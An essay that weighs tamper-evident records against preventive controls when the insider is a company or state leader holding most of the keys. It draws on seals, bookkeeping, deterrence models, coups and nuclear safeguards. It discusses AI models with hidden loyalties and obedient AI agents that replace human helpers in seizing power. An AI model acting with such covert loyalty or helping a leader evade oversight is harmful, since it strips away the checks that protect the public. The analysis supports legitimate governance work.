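# Tamper evidence versus prevention against insiders who hold most of the keys

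## The insider who holds most of the keys, and two kinds of safeguard

Tamper evidence and prevention are two ways to protect a system from people who might misuse it. Prevention is meant to make a forbidden act impossible, or at least impractical. Tamper evidence is meant to ensure that if someone does succeed, the act leaves a sign that someone else can find. Designers of medicine bottles and bank computers have long had to choose between the two or combine them. The choice is hardest when the person to guard against is the head of the organisation, such as an AI company or a government, and can override nearly every safeguard in it.

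Suppose the head of an AI company wants to alter a model without the board finding out. Company rules require the security team to approve access to the model's files, so she orders the team to approve it. One engineer objects and she dismisses him. She tells an administrator to change the alarm settings and to delete the night's entries from the access record, which lists who opened which file and when. By morning the model has been altered and the company's record shows no sign of it. However, the system also sends every entry within seconds to an outside firm that she doesn't control. Anyone who compares the two records will find that entries are missing from the company's. If she had cut the connection beforehand, they would instead find a gap of several hours in the firm's copy. People disagree about whether such a copy is worth having, since it did not prevent the change.

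### A safe, a sealed jar and two ledgers

A bank safe is a familiar example of prevention, although the word slightly overstates what a safe does. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), an engineering paper, gives bank safes as an example of "tamper resistance" because they make physical access difficult, which raises the effort and cost of an attack. In *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006), Roger Johnston, who then led a team that tested security devices at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says that locks work the same way. They delay and discourage a determined intruder but rarely do more.

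A sealed jar reveals tampering instead of preventing it. In the ancient Near East, the owner closed a jar with a clay stopper and pressed or rolled a carved seal over the clay while it was soft. Anybody could open the jar, but doing so destroyed the pattern, and an intruder without the carved seal had trouble making it again. Johnston objects to the phrase "tamper-proof seal" because seals are often easy to break but need to be hard to repair, and a seal that nobody could disturb would hold no evidence of a disturbance. The reference-work entry *Tamper Evidence* similarly says that tampering should cause an irreversible physical change that a later audit can observe. The company head can easily break into the record, so this kind of safeguard depends on how hard it is for her to put the record back as it was.

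Tamper evidence differs from detection because a trace can sit unnoticed forever. Detection means that somebody discovers the act, whether through an alarm during the break-in or an inspection a year later. Johnston's group asked 72 tamper-detection experts at a conference on seals to pick out food and drug packages that an undergraduate had quickly altered with readily available tools. The experts did no better than random guessing. The group also forged clay seal impressions with materials available thousands of years ago, and volunteers misjudged them nearly a third of the time. The one reliable flaw in the forgeries was that they were 7.5 to 9.5 per cent too small, because the casts had shrunk as they dried. An inspector would probably miss that without a genuine impression to hold beside the fake. The outside firm's copy of the access record likewise gives an inspector a genuine version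 for comparison.

Banks kept paired records long before computers. Under double-entry bookkeeping, as Anderson's *Banking and Bookkeeping* (2020) describes it, a firm that sells $100 of goods on credit posts a $100 credit in its sales account and a $100 debit in its account of money owed to it. The books must sum to zero at the end of the day, and in all but the smallest firms different clerks kept them. A clerk who invents an entry in one book therefore unbalances the two, unless a colleague fakes the matching entry. Ross Anderson, a security engineer who had worked in banking, sums up the bank's approach as prevent, detect, recover. Cashiers can easily take cash from the drawer, so the bank counts the money every day and pursues what is missing vigorously enough to deter theft.

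Deterrence means discouraging an act by making its expected penalty greater than its expected gain. It works on the cashier's decision beforehand, so the cashier has to know about the count. It also needs somebody willing to impose the penalty, and that further arrangement is called accountability. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences are easy to leave out. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on control of frontier AI, argues that a record by itself yields only answerability, meaning that someone can now demand an explanation. It says of accountability that "the name is decoration" if the explanation can lead to no correction or sanction.

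All of these terms apply to the company head. The outside firm's copy is tamper evidence even if nobody opens it. An auditor who compares it with the company's version detects her tampering. If she had foreseen the comparison and left the model alone, the copy would have deterred her. She is accountable to the board if it can question her about the discrepancy and remove her.

### Two ways to make a stolen key worthless

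Security engineers' standard way of describing the choice comes from protecting cryptographic keys, the secret numbers that unlock coded messages. Anderson (2020), in *Tamper Resistance*, recounts that after the Walker family had sold US Navy key material to the Russians for over twenty years, engineers set out to reduce the street value of such material to zero. They could use tamper-resistant devices, from which nobody can readily extract the key, or tamper-evident devices, which would make extraction obvious. Couriers once carried paper keys in tamper-evident "tattle-tale containers".

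An obvious theft is worth nothing to the thief because a stolen key is useful to a buyer only while its owner keeps using it, and an owner who finds the container broken will switch to a new key. Tamper evidence is as effective as prevention here, but only because the victim has an easy remedy and the thief's gain depends on secrecy. Neither condition holds for everything a company head might do. For example, if she copies a model to a private server, she still has the copy after the theft is discovered the next morning.

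One device can also serve both plans. By about 2000, better security modules for banks (sealed computers that guard the keys protecting customers' PINs) had their cores set in a block of hard epoxy. An attacker had to cut or drill through it, which was slow, and a guard might see this happening or an inspector might notice it afterwards. Anderson doubts that a guard would notice, because the guard is watching a specialist repair equipment that the guard does not understand.

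A similar question now divides writers on AI chips, where some proposals would build compliance checks into hardware that the chips' owner physically controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that tamper resistance need not be absolute. Against weaker attackers, it should make circumvention more expensive than compliance. Against the strongest, such as a state attacking its own chips in breach of a treaty, it is enough that the attack leaves evidence for later inspection, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring of nuclear material. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also calls for evidence that an inspector can easily notice and the attacker cannot easily hide, but ideally preventive features would stop the attack. Inspections can only be so thorough, and prevention reduces the need to trust everyone who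 can touch the machine. That is a good reason to prefer prevention where it is available, though it often isn't available against an insider who can order the barriers removed.

### What "most of the keys" means

A key, in the wider sense, is the power to override a safeguard. An insider holds most of the keys to a system with *n* safeguards if they can override all but *k* of them, where *k* is small but at least one. What the insider can do then depends on whether the remaining *k* safeguards block forbidden acts or record them. A forbidden act goes ahead once the insider has overridden every safeguard that blocks it. It stays hidden only if the insider has also dealt with every safeguard that records it and with the people who read the records.

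Suppose the company head controls nine of ten safeguards. If the tenth is a second signature that the system requires and only an outsider can give, she cannot alter the model, and prevention has worked against someone with nearly total power. If the tenth is the outside copy, she can alter the model but leaves a trace. Anderson gives practical reasons from banking that help explain why someone might still choose the copy, even though the signature looks clearly better here. Systems fail at weekends and an engineer has to get in. Administrators need full access to do their jobs, and requiring two people for every action they take is too tedious to sustain, although with care the bank can make those actions auditable. Some executives have to make large decisions quickly. He estimates that a real bank may have thirty or forty people it simply has to trust, including the chief executive and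 the top system administrators, and he advises keeping the number down, paying them well and watching them discreetly.

The size of *n* matters far less than whether the last few safeguards are truly outside the insider's reach. Anderson points out that modern ledgers may all be views of a single database, in which case someone with physical access and an editing tool might change both sides of the books at once. Keeping two ledgers would then protect the bank from that person no better than keeping one. Insiders can also often use the powers they have to gain others. One way to find the limits of their reach is to list what they can override directly, add whatever those powers would let them obtain, and repeat until the list stops growing. For example, a company head who can dismiss the holder of the second signature and appoint a successor controls that signature too.

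An insider's reach can come from formal authority, technical access or influence, and an organisation that checks only one of these will overcount its safeguards. Formal authority is the power the rules grant to order, approve, appoint and dismiss. Technical access is the practical ability to open the file or switch off the alarm, which a junior administrator may have and a chief executive may lack. Influence is the ability to sway the people who hold the other keys, through friendship, fear, habit or a plausible story. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on hidden tampering with AI models, includes all three in its explanation of why executives differ from ordinary insiders. Senior leaders often have authority to override security controls, they can justify unusual access as a business need, and they may influence the internal reviews that would examine it.

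Influence is the route that designers most often forget. Banks used to split the master key of a security module into two or three parts and keep them in different safes under different departments. When the module broke, the custodians were supposed to erase the key, let the engineer do the repair and then reload the parts themselves. Anderson reports that managers often gave the engineer the parts to save effort. One dishonest engineer, who had no authority over anyone and no key of his own, had them type the parts into a laptop that secretly recorded them. At the top of a firm, influence comes more through social ties. Outside directors are there to check the chief executive on the shareholders' behalf, but in Anderson's experience they tend to be friendly with the chief executive.

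Distance is a poor test of independence for the same reason. *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components*, an entry in the US standards agency NIST's catalogue of security controls, advises organisations to keep audit records on a physically different system from the one being audited, so that compromising one does not compromise both. This is sound against a hacker but does little against a company head who can give orders to the administrators of both machines. A companion entry, NIST's *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*, is closer to the problem. It notes that people with privileged access who are being audited may inhibit the auditing or modify the records.

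Even when a record is outside an insider's control, the insider can control what its readers see. Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have about €2.1 billion in the Philippines that nobody could later find. Anderson notes that for three years its auditors had relied on screenshots the company supplied instead of checking its bank statements with the banks. If the auditors had asked, the executives could not have controlled an honest bank's answer.

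Some safeguards work even against the person in charge. Some vineyards pass off cheap blended wine as vintage, and a seal designed by the vineyard itself would be useless against this fraud. Bottles of South African wine therefore carry a government-regulated seal with a unique serial number. According to Anderson's *Security Printing and Seals* (2020), the seal does not prove a fraud, but it makes inspection and audit harder for a dishonest vintner to evade. Anderson also describes system administrators on IBM's old MVS operating system, who could do anything on the machine except find out which of their activities the auditor was monitoring. They therefore could not know which misdeeds would go unnoticed.

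If the insider also holds that last key, both kinds of safeguard fail. She can remove every barrier, so nothing prevents the act. She can also rewrite both copies of the record so that they agree, or leave them in disagreement if she controls the career, salary or safety of everyone who might compare them. Better engineering does not help, because every scheme for producing evidence depends on some person or body who is free to examine it and speak about it. Without such a recipient, only the offender has the evidence. The choice between prevention and tamper evidence therefore arises only for insiders who lack total control, and much of the practical work is making sure that no insider has it.

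### Why the question comes up about AI

So far, leaders have generally fallen short of total control because they needed other people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might seize a state, observes that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. It warns that sufficiently capable AI could do that work while obeying one person, and could even have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve that person that outsiders would struggle to detect. Each human helper holds a key and might refuse to use it, and also sees evidence and might report it. A leader who replaces a security team with obedient AI agents therefore gains the team's keys and removes its potential whistleblowers.

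Prevention alone is unlikely to be enough against these insiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that even leading developers have acknowledged that their current security cannot defend against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working with a foreign intelligence service. A chief executive may have less technical skill than such insiders, but has authority over the defenders. Forethought wants security at AI companies to hold against senior executives too, and concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections it recommends. It relies partly on protections that no leader can remove alone, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service. Employees used to provide some resistance because leaders needed their work. Where AI takes over that work, someone has to decide deliberately which keys to keep from the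 leader.

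## Why a safeguard that can be defeated may still deter

Most front doors would not stop a determined burglar, yet most houses are safe. In *Computer Security in the Real World*, Butler Lampson attributes this to value, locks and punishment. A burglar weighs the value of the goods against the risk of punishment, which Lampson defines as the severity of the punishment times the chance of receiving it. Locks keep out only casual intruders, and most of the protection comes from police and courts. Safe deposit boxes are much more secure, but they are expensive and inconvenient, so people use them only for valuables they seldom need. Lampson concludes that detecting attacks, recovering from them and punishing the attackers matter more than prevention.

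An insider who holds most of the keys can open most of the locks, so it is mainly the threat of punishment that restrains her. Lampson does not say whether that threat is enough to deter her. His paper does not cover human security, except to remark that bribing an insider is often the easiest way into a system. He also makes an exception for national security, where the stakes are higher and no police or courts can punish the attackers. A head of government who appoints the chief of police may have equally little to fear.

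### Five premises

The argument for keeping a safeguard that the insider can defeat has five premises:

1. Defeating the safeguard leaves a sign.
2. Someone outside the insider's control finds the sign.
3. That person or body can stop the act or impose a cost on the insider.
4. The insider expects this when she decides whether to act.
5. The cost she expects outweighs the gain she expects.

If all five hold, she leaves the system alone, even though the safeguard could not have stopped her.

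The first three premises must all hold for the insider to face consequences, so their probabilities multiply. If tampering leaves a sign four times in five, an outsider finds that sign four times in five, and the outsider can then act on it four times in five, the insider faces consequences only about half the time. The fourth premise concerns her beliefs, which may not match the facts. A fake camera, for example, can deter a thief until somebody tests it.

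Accountability is a reasonable substitute for prevention when someone can detect an act promptly and undo it. For example, a board that learns of an altered model can restore the earlier version from a backup, provided the company head could not alter the backup too. If an act could do catastrophic harm at once, evidence found the next day does not help the victims, so prevention is the better choice wherever it is available.

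### How large a gain would tempt her

The fifth premise compares quantities, and a small model in the tradition of Gary Becker's 1968 economic theory of crime is enough to examine it. Becker's theory treats an offence as a gamble that a person takes when it looks worthwhile.

Let *V* be what the insider gains if the act succeeds and *L* what she loses if it fails. Let *d* be the chance that someone exposes the act in time to stop it, and *q* the chance that it succeeds if nobody does. She succeeds only if she escapes timely exposure and the act then works, which has probability (1 − d)q. Otherwise she pays the penalty. On average she comes out ahead when

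(1 − d)q × V > (1 − (1 − d)q) × L

Rearranging gives the ratio of gain to penalty above which she acts:

V/L > (1 − (1 − d)q) / ((1 − d)q)

If an unexposed attempt succeeds four times in five, so that *q* is 0.8, the threshold depends on *d* as follows:

| Chance of exposure in time (d) | Chance that the act succeeds | She acts if V/L exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 1.5 |
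| 0.9 | 8% | 11.5 |

If there is no chance of timely exposure, the insider will act for a gain of a little over a quarter of what she stands to lose. If the chance of timely exposure, *d*, is 50%, the gain has to be one and a half times the loss, and at *d* = 0.99 it has to be 124 times the loss.

The formula contains *q* and (1 − d) only as a product, so a record that leads to timely exposure half the time deters the insider as much as a lock that stops half of all attempts. If a second signature cut *q* from 0.8 to 0.4 and there were no chance of timely exposure (d = 0), the threshold would again be 1.5.

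Harsher penalties are a poor substitute for exposure. At *d* = 0, the penalty would have to be 46 times as large to deter her as strongly as a 90 per cent chance of timely exposure would, and no such increase is possible for someone who already risks life in prison.

The model assumes that timely exposure always stops the act and brings the penalty, that an attempt that fails for any other reason brings the same penalty, and that a successful attempt is never penalized. It also assumes that the insider measures gain and loss on one scale, neither enjoys nor fears risk for its own sake, and loses nothing by staying within the rules. Finally, it assumes that she knows *d* and *q*, though a real leader surrounded by flatterers may be badly wrong about both. The exact thresholds therefore matter less than how they change.

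Zhu's University of Essex thesis on leaders who stay beyond their terms provides some evidence on *q* for heads of government. It counts 83 attempts between 1945 and 2023, of which 77 per cent succeeded. Classical military coups succeed about half the time. The 77 per cent is close to 0.8, but the thesis defines attempts broadly, and 37 of them consisted of making re-election legal. The count also includes attempts that opponents noticed and blocked, so the figure is closer to (1 − d)q than to *q*. It presumably leaves out leaders who didn't try because they expected to lose.

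### Catching offenders and punishing them harder

Research on ordinary crime also suggests that exposure deters more than severity. *Deterrence*, a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, finds that the certainty of getting caught deters people and that lengthening already long sentences adds little. In Florida, offending hardly falls at eighteen, even though penalties rise sharply when offenders move from juvenile to adult courts. In Richmond, Virginia, the threat of much longer federal sentences for gun crime had no apparent effect. But under California's "three strikes" law, people with two strikes, who faced 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than comparable people with one. Evidence for certainty includes a randomised experiment that roughly doubled police patrols at high-crime places, where total crime calls fell by 6 to 13 per cent.

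Nagin adds two qualifications that matter for leaders. First, the certainty of punishment is the product of the probabilities that the police catch the offender, a prosecutor brings charges, a court convicts and a sentence follows, and almost all the evidence concerns the first of these. Second, being caught has to lead to something unpleasant, though it need not be drastic. In one experiment, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail gave people who owed court fines a powerful incentive to pay. It is less settled how much the speed of punishment matters. In a review, Tyler (2024) ranks speed second, after likelihood and ahead of severity, while Nagin notes that researchers have given it little attention and that its effect is unclear even in theory.

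Much of this may not apply to a president or a chief executive. Researchers could study burglars' risk of arrest and leave the later steps to the courts because burglars do not appoint prosecutors, but a leader may be able to stop the process at any step. Her offences also look more like fraud than robbery, since she plans them at length and carries them out through offices and records. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected.

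Nagin suggests that the informal consequences of arrest, such as the loss of social and economic standing, may far outweigh the legal ones. This may be especially true for leaders, who have a great deal of standing to lose. So the general advice to raise the odds of exposure before lengthening sentences probably holds for them, although the measured effects do not carry over.

The police research also supports treating *d* as exposure in time. In *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police*, Nagin, Solow and Lum distinguish police acting as "apprehension agents", who arrest people after a crime, from police acting as "sentinels", whose presence where a crime might happen makes the offender doubt that he can finish it. An offender who fails to finish gains nothing and still risks arrest, whereas an arrest afterwards cannot undo the crime. They find good evidence that sentinels deter crime,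 but only a few suggestive studies that arrests do.

Their equation for a worthwhile target helps explain the difference. If we ignore the minor terms, a crime is worthwhile when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. An offender who keeps the gain even when caught will therefore go ahead whenever the gain exceeds the penalty, even if arrest is certain. In the model above, exposure also takes away the gain, so the gain needed to make the crime worthwhile rises without limit as *d* approaches one.

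### The covert adversary

Cryptographers have precisely defined an opponent who fears exposure. They design fixed sequences of messages, called protocols, that let people who distrust one another compute something together, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing their private inputs. The classic designs assume either a semi-honest opponent, who follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from the messages, or a malicious one, who will do anything. Protocols that guard only against semi-honest opponents give weak protection, and those that guard against malicious ones have usually been too slow to use.

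Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, propose an opponent between one who follows the protocol and one who cheats regardless of detection. This opponent is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught. They think this describes much of business, politics and diplomacy, where people cannot risk the embarrassment of being caught. Each protocol has a deterrence factor ε between zero and one. Whenever a party cheats in a way that could succeed, the honest parties detect it with probability at least ε.

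Their main protocol achieves this with a spot check. One party must send the other a scrambled program, and could send one that computes the wrong thing. So the sender prepares two copies, and the receiver picks one at random to have unscrambled. A sender who has corrupted one copy has a one-in-two chance of being caught. If there are ten copies and the receiver checks all but one, the chance rises to nine in ten. The protocol's weakest variant takes only about twice the work of one that protects against semi-honest opponents.

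Parts of the definition also apply outside cryptography. Aumann and Lindell considered a simpler rule, under which cheating only had to make the messages statistically different from honest ones. They rejected it because the honest parties might have no practical way to notice the difference. Their definition requires the protocol itself to check for cheating. The protocol must also have almost no chance of accusing an honest party, since otherwise a cheat could blame a fault in the system.

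Crashes raise the same problem, because a party that stops halfway may be cheating or may have a broken computer. Aumann and Lindell argue that honest parties can save each message to disk and resume, so an unrecoverable crash at the critical moment would be highly suspicious. A company head who cuts the connection to an outside record and calls it a network fault is making a similar excuse.

Under one version of Aumann and Lindell's definition, a cheat who gets caught may already have learned the other parties' secrets, while under the strongest version she learns nothing. The difference is greatest when detection is certain (ε = 1). The strongest version then gives the same security as a protocol built to withstand malicious opponents, because she is always caught before she learns anything. Under the other version she can still take the secrets and accept the consequences. Aumann and Lindell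 acknowledge that some opponents will weigh the benefits of cheating against the risk and go ahead.

### If success removes the punisher

A leader who seizes a state can take over its police, courts and archives. Evidence that surfaces afterwards adds nothing to *d*, because the act is complete. It may not lead to a penalty either, because the people who would have imposed one have been dismissed, jailed or killed. This is the most serious objection to relying on evidence against a head of government.

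South Korean prosecutors once came close to making success a legal defense for a coup. General Chun Doo-hwan took control of the army in December 1979 and openly seized power in May 1980, when troops killed more than 200 civilians in the city of Kwangju. *Martial Lawlessness* (West, 1997) recounts that prosecutors investigated the killings for fourteen months and confirmed that innocent citizens had died. In July 1995 they nevertheless declined to bring charges of insurrection or treason, reasoning that a regime that had effectively seized power had acted with a political validity that courts could not judge.

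Mass protests and a corruption scandal overturned that decision within months. In August 1996 a court convicted Chun and his successor, Roh Tae-woo, of insurrection, treason and corruption. So Chun's success had not permanently protected him from punishment. But he had already served eight years as president, and a pardon freed both men at the end of 1997. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Prosecution Fails to Recover Chun Doo-hwan's Yeonhui-dong Residence*, an attempt to seize his house for unpaid fines failed because the claim had expired with his death.

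The model can include punishment of this kind by giving an insider who succeeds a chance *r* of incurring the penalty *L* later, which raises the threshold by exactly *r*. With *q* at 0.8 and no timely exposure, even certain punishment afterwards would raise the threshold only from 0.25 to 1.25. An even chance of timely exposure alone would raise it to 1.5. Delay, pardons and death further weaken late punishment as a deterrent.

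Late punishment can also backfire. West mentions predictions that the trials would make other dictators less willing to give up power, although he thinks they might instead encourage restraint. A leader who already expects prosecution on leaving office loses something by obeying the rules. If that loss is half of *L*, the threshold drops from 1.5 back to 0.25, even with a 50 per cent chance of timely exposure.

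Exposure is also useless if nobody who learns of the act can stop it. In Zhu's data, the most flagrant methods of staying in power never failed. They worked for all ten leaders who removed term limits and all seven who made themselves leader for life. Zhu concludes that the leader's control of the courts, the legislature and the security forces decided the outcome. Everyone could see what the leader was doing, so the second premise held in these cases, but the third did not.

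One reply from defenders of tamper evidence is that a leader usually needs helpers, who may be punished even if she is not. A general or an administrator gets a small share of the gain, and the leader may later abandon him to satisfy the public. Suppose the act needs five helpers and the existence of a record gives each an independent one-in-ten chance of refusing. All five then cooperate only 59 per cent of the time. If one refusal is enough to defeat the act, *q* falls from 0.8 to about 0.47 and the threshold rises from 0.25 to about 1.1, even without timely exposure.

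The Korean record gives this reply only partial support. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that after parliament lifted the time limit on prosecution, officials prepared to question 53 people implicated in the mutiny and the killings. In the corruption inquiry, people who knew about Roh's hidden money began to confess in the hope of saving themselves. But prosecutors charged only 16 former officers over the coup and the massacre. They dropped the cases against 22 lower-ranking men and spared 33 others investigated over Kwangju. Helpers who expect that kind of leniency have less reason to refuse, so deterrence depends heavily on what the law threatens them with. The reply fails altogether if obedient AI systems do the helpers' work.

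Another reply is that nobody knows beforehand whether a seizure of power will succeed. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a global registry at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups between 1945 and early 2026, along with 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies, which are plots thwarted before the plotters acted. Conspiracies make up about a quarter of the listed events, so timely exposure does happen. However, the registry cannot include plots that nobody discovered, and many of the plotters held far fewer keys than a head of government.

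When an attempt fails, the punisher is still in place, so even late evidence can lead to punishment. In the model, every failure brings the penalty, but an insider whose failed attempt leaves no trace may go unpunished. If investigators could trace only a fifth of failures to her, the threshold of 0.25 would drop to 0.05. A durable record would raise it again, which would help deter her, though only slightly if she is likely to succeed.

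Rivals abroad are also beyond a new dictator's control. The United States cut off aid to Burma after the massacre and coup of 1988, and it suspended military exports to China after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. For national security reasons, it took no comparable step against South Korea's Chun Doo-hwan, and Ronald Reagan received him in Washington in early 1981. A foreign government may act on good evidence if that suits its interests, so an insider with powerful friends can take the threat less seriously.

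The objection is much weaker when the insider is the head of a company. She may gain control of her board, but she doesn't control the country's courts and regulators, which can still use a record that surfaces a year later. She escapes them only if the act also gives her power over the state, which is the outcome that concerns people who worry about AI-enabled coups.

### Evidence as an excuse for weak locks

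Even if tamper evidence deters, an organisation may use it as a reason to neglect prevention. Lampson observes that people judge from experience how little security they can get away with, because security costs money and gets in the way of work. A tamper-evident record is attractive because it costs little and never makes anybody wait for a second signature. It also lets a leader tell the board that she is accountable while she removes the controls that would slow her down.

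Such a trade can easily leave the organisation worse off. Suppose a second signature limits an attempt's chance of success to 40 per cent, and the company replaces it with a record that is supposed to expose half of all attempts in time. Then *q* rises to 0.8, *d* rises to 0.5, and the chance of success is still 40 per cent. But if the record exposes only one attempt in five in time, because the auditor is slow or reads it only once a quarter, the chance of success is 64 per cent and the threshold falls from 1.5 to about 0.56. The mistake may go unnoticed for years because an unread record, unlike a missing signature, doesn't hold up anyone's work.

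The objection is a good reason to keep existing barriers when adding records. It is weaker when the barrier would not have stopped the person in question. If the company head can have the signature rule waived with a phone call, the rule never lowered her chance of success, and a record she cannot waive is an improvement. The rule should still stay, because it stops everyone who cannot make that call.

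## How soon the evidence must arrive

An auditor who reads the outside copy of an access record once a quarter may find complete evidence of a takeover that ended two months ago. The evidence is timely only if someone can still use it to stop the act, which requires that

time to detect + time to verify + time to act < time to finish

The time to detect runs from the insider's first forbidden step until someone outside her control notices a sign of it. The time to verify is spent ruling out innocent explanations, such as a network fault. The time to act ends when someone with enough power has stopped her, and the time to finish ends when it is too late to stop or undo the act. In the deterrence model, *d* is the chance that this inequality holds.

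The left side is a sum, so a fast alarm may be of little use if the board responds slowly. If the alert arrives within a minute but the directors need a fortnight's notice to meet, the insider has at least a fortnight to act.

### Nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards are built on this idea. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants in states that have promised to use them only for peaceful purposes. A state that breaks its promise is an extreme case of an insider who holds most of the keys, since it owns the plant, employs the operators and commands the police at the gate. Inspectors cannot stop it from removing plutonium from the building, so they attach seals to containers and equipment, leave cameras running, and check the material against the plant's accounts.

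According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), safeguards exist to verify that states keep their undertakings. This reassures other countries and deters cheating "through the risk of early detection", although the agency accepts that this deterrence is essentially impossible to quantify. An older IAEA guide calls safeguards a warning system and says this role is relevant in very few cases, if any.

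To decide how soon evidence must arrive, the agency starts with the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material from which it cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It then estimates the conversion time, which is how long the state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary also lists targets for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion, meaning the removal of material for a forbidden use.

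| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection target (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

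The conversion times are pessimistic. They assume that the state has already built and tested its conversion plant and made all the non-nuclear parts, and they exclude the time needed to assemble a bomb from the finished metal. Even so, the detection targets look loose. A state that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could have the metal parts ready in ten days, and inspectors who met their one-month target might discover the loss nearly three weeks later. For irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, the target equals the longest estimated conversion time. According to the 2001 edition, detection time should roughly match conversion time, which leaves little or no time to verify the evidence and act on it.

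The agency allowed longer targets in states where it had concluded there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity. It has since moved towards inspection plans tailored to each state. The 2022 edition defines detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on the way to a bomb.

Verification takes time partly because measurements are imprecise. In 2001 the agency designed its accounting tests to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion where it wanted high confidence, and a 20 per cent chance where low confidence was enough. It usually accepted a false-alarm rate of up to 5 per cent, so as many as five in a hundred honest sets of accounts might look wrong, and inspectors would have to investigate each one before accusing anybody. The agency also treats a detached seal or a refusal to admit inspectors as a possible anomaly, so a state cannot escape suspicion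 by obstructing the check.

A state might also divert its nuclear material slowly. The IAEA distinguishes an abrupt diversion, in which a significant quantity leaves in one action, from a protracted diversion, in which small amounts add up over an accounting period. It uses periodic checks during the year to detect abrupt diversions and a full accounting for the period to detect protracted ones. To hide the loss, the state may borrow material from another plant during an inspection or replace real fuel with dummy fuel.

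### How well seals reveal tampering

If an intruder can open a seal and restore it, the seal will never provide evidence of the intrusion. Roger Johnston's group at Los Alamos tested how often this is possible. Johnston and Garcia studied 94 designs in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, and the group's tests eventually covered 244. These ranged from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones, and their prices varied by a factor of 10,000. Over half were used for critical applications, and 19 per cent played a role in nuclear safeguards.

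Defeating a seal meant opening it and then resealing or replacing it without detection. One person using low-tech methods could defeat every design, half of them in less than a minute.

Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006), in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, conclude that neither seals nor tamper-evident packaging detect tampering reliably, partly because a conventional seal has to store the evidence of a break-in until an inspector comes, which gives the intruder time to hide or erase it. They propose "anti-evidence" seals, which hold secret information from the start and destroy it as soon as someone opens the container. To hide the break-in, the intruder has to recreate that information, which is much harder than repairing a scratch.

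The results are a stronger argument against careless inspection than against seals in general. Johnston's group found that most of its attacks had simple countermeasures, but these worked only if inspectors knew what to look for. Los Alamos National Laboratory also points out that defeating a seal does not mean defeating the whole security programme. A plant that keeps accounts and uses cameras has other ways to notice that something is missing.

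### North Korea, December 2002

North Korea did not need to bypass seals secretly. Its reactor and related plants at Nyongbyon had been idle since a 1994 agreement with the United States, and the IAEA monitored the freeze with seals and cameras. The agreement began to collapse in October 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of a secret uranium enrichment programme. The United States and its partners then suspended the fuel oil shipments that North Korea received in return for the freeze. The seals at Nyongbyon could not reveal enrichment at a site inspectors had never visited.

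On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it would restart the plants and asked it to remove the seals and cameras. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, replied the same day. According to the IAEA's record, he urged North Korea not to touch the equipment, warned that doing so would breach its safeguards agreement, and proposed an urgent meeting of technical experts.

Nine days later, North Korea cut most of the seals at the reactor and interfered with the cameras, the IAEA (2002) reported. North Korea then removed the seals from a pond that held about 8,000 irradiated fuel rods, by the IAEA's count. The rods contained a significant amount of plutonium. By 24 December, according to the IAEA, North Korea had also cut most of the seals at the fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants.

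Inspectors watched as the seals came off and officials turned the cameras to the wall. The IAEA later recounted that the inspectors recovered the tapes from all 15 cameras while about a hundred North Korean officials and staff looked on. North Korea told the inspectors to leave immediately, and the IAEA scheduled their departure for 31 December. ElBaradei had warned that losing the inspectors as well as the equipment would practically end the agency's ability to monitor the programme.

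The warning came nine days before the first seal was cut, and there was almost nothing to verify, but the response was too slow. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003. On 12 February the IAEA's board referred the case to the UN Security Council, which discussed it on 9 April and took no action. By then more than three months had passed since the seals came off the pond, longer than the agency's highest estimate for turning plutonium in irradiated fuel into bomb parts. North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later.

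Other governments had plenty of time to respond, since nearly four years passed between the cutting of the seals and the test, but they had no response that they were both able and willing to use. The IAEA could report a breach but could not reverse it, and a military strike risked a war within artillery range of Seoul.

The seals still had some value. The fuel rods were still in the pond when the freeze ended, though the fuel oil may have done as much to keep them there as the fear of detection. Other governments also learned within days which material North Korea could now reach. Without seals and cameras, North Korea might have started reprocessing months earlier, while other governments argued about whether it had.

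### Where the point of no return lies

It is hard to estimate how long a seizure of power takes to complete. A leader is safe once no outside body can undo the seizure, even if she does not yet control everything. That may happen early, because the people who could stop her are an obvious first target.

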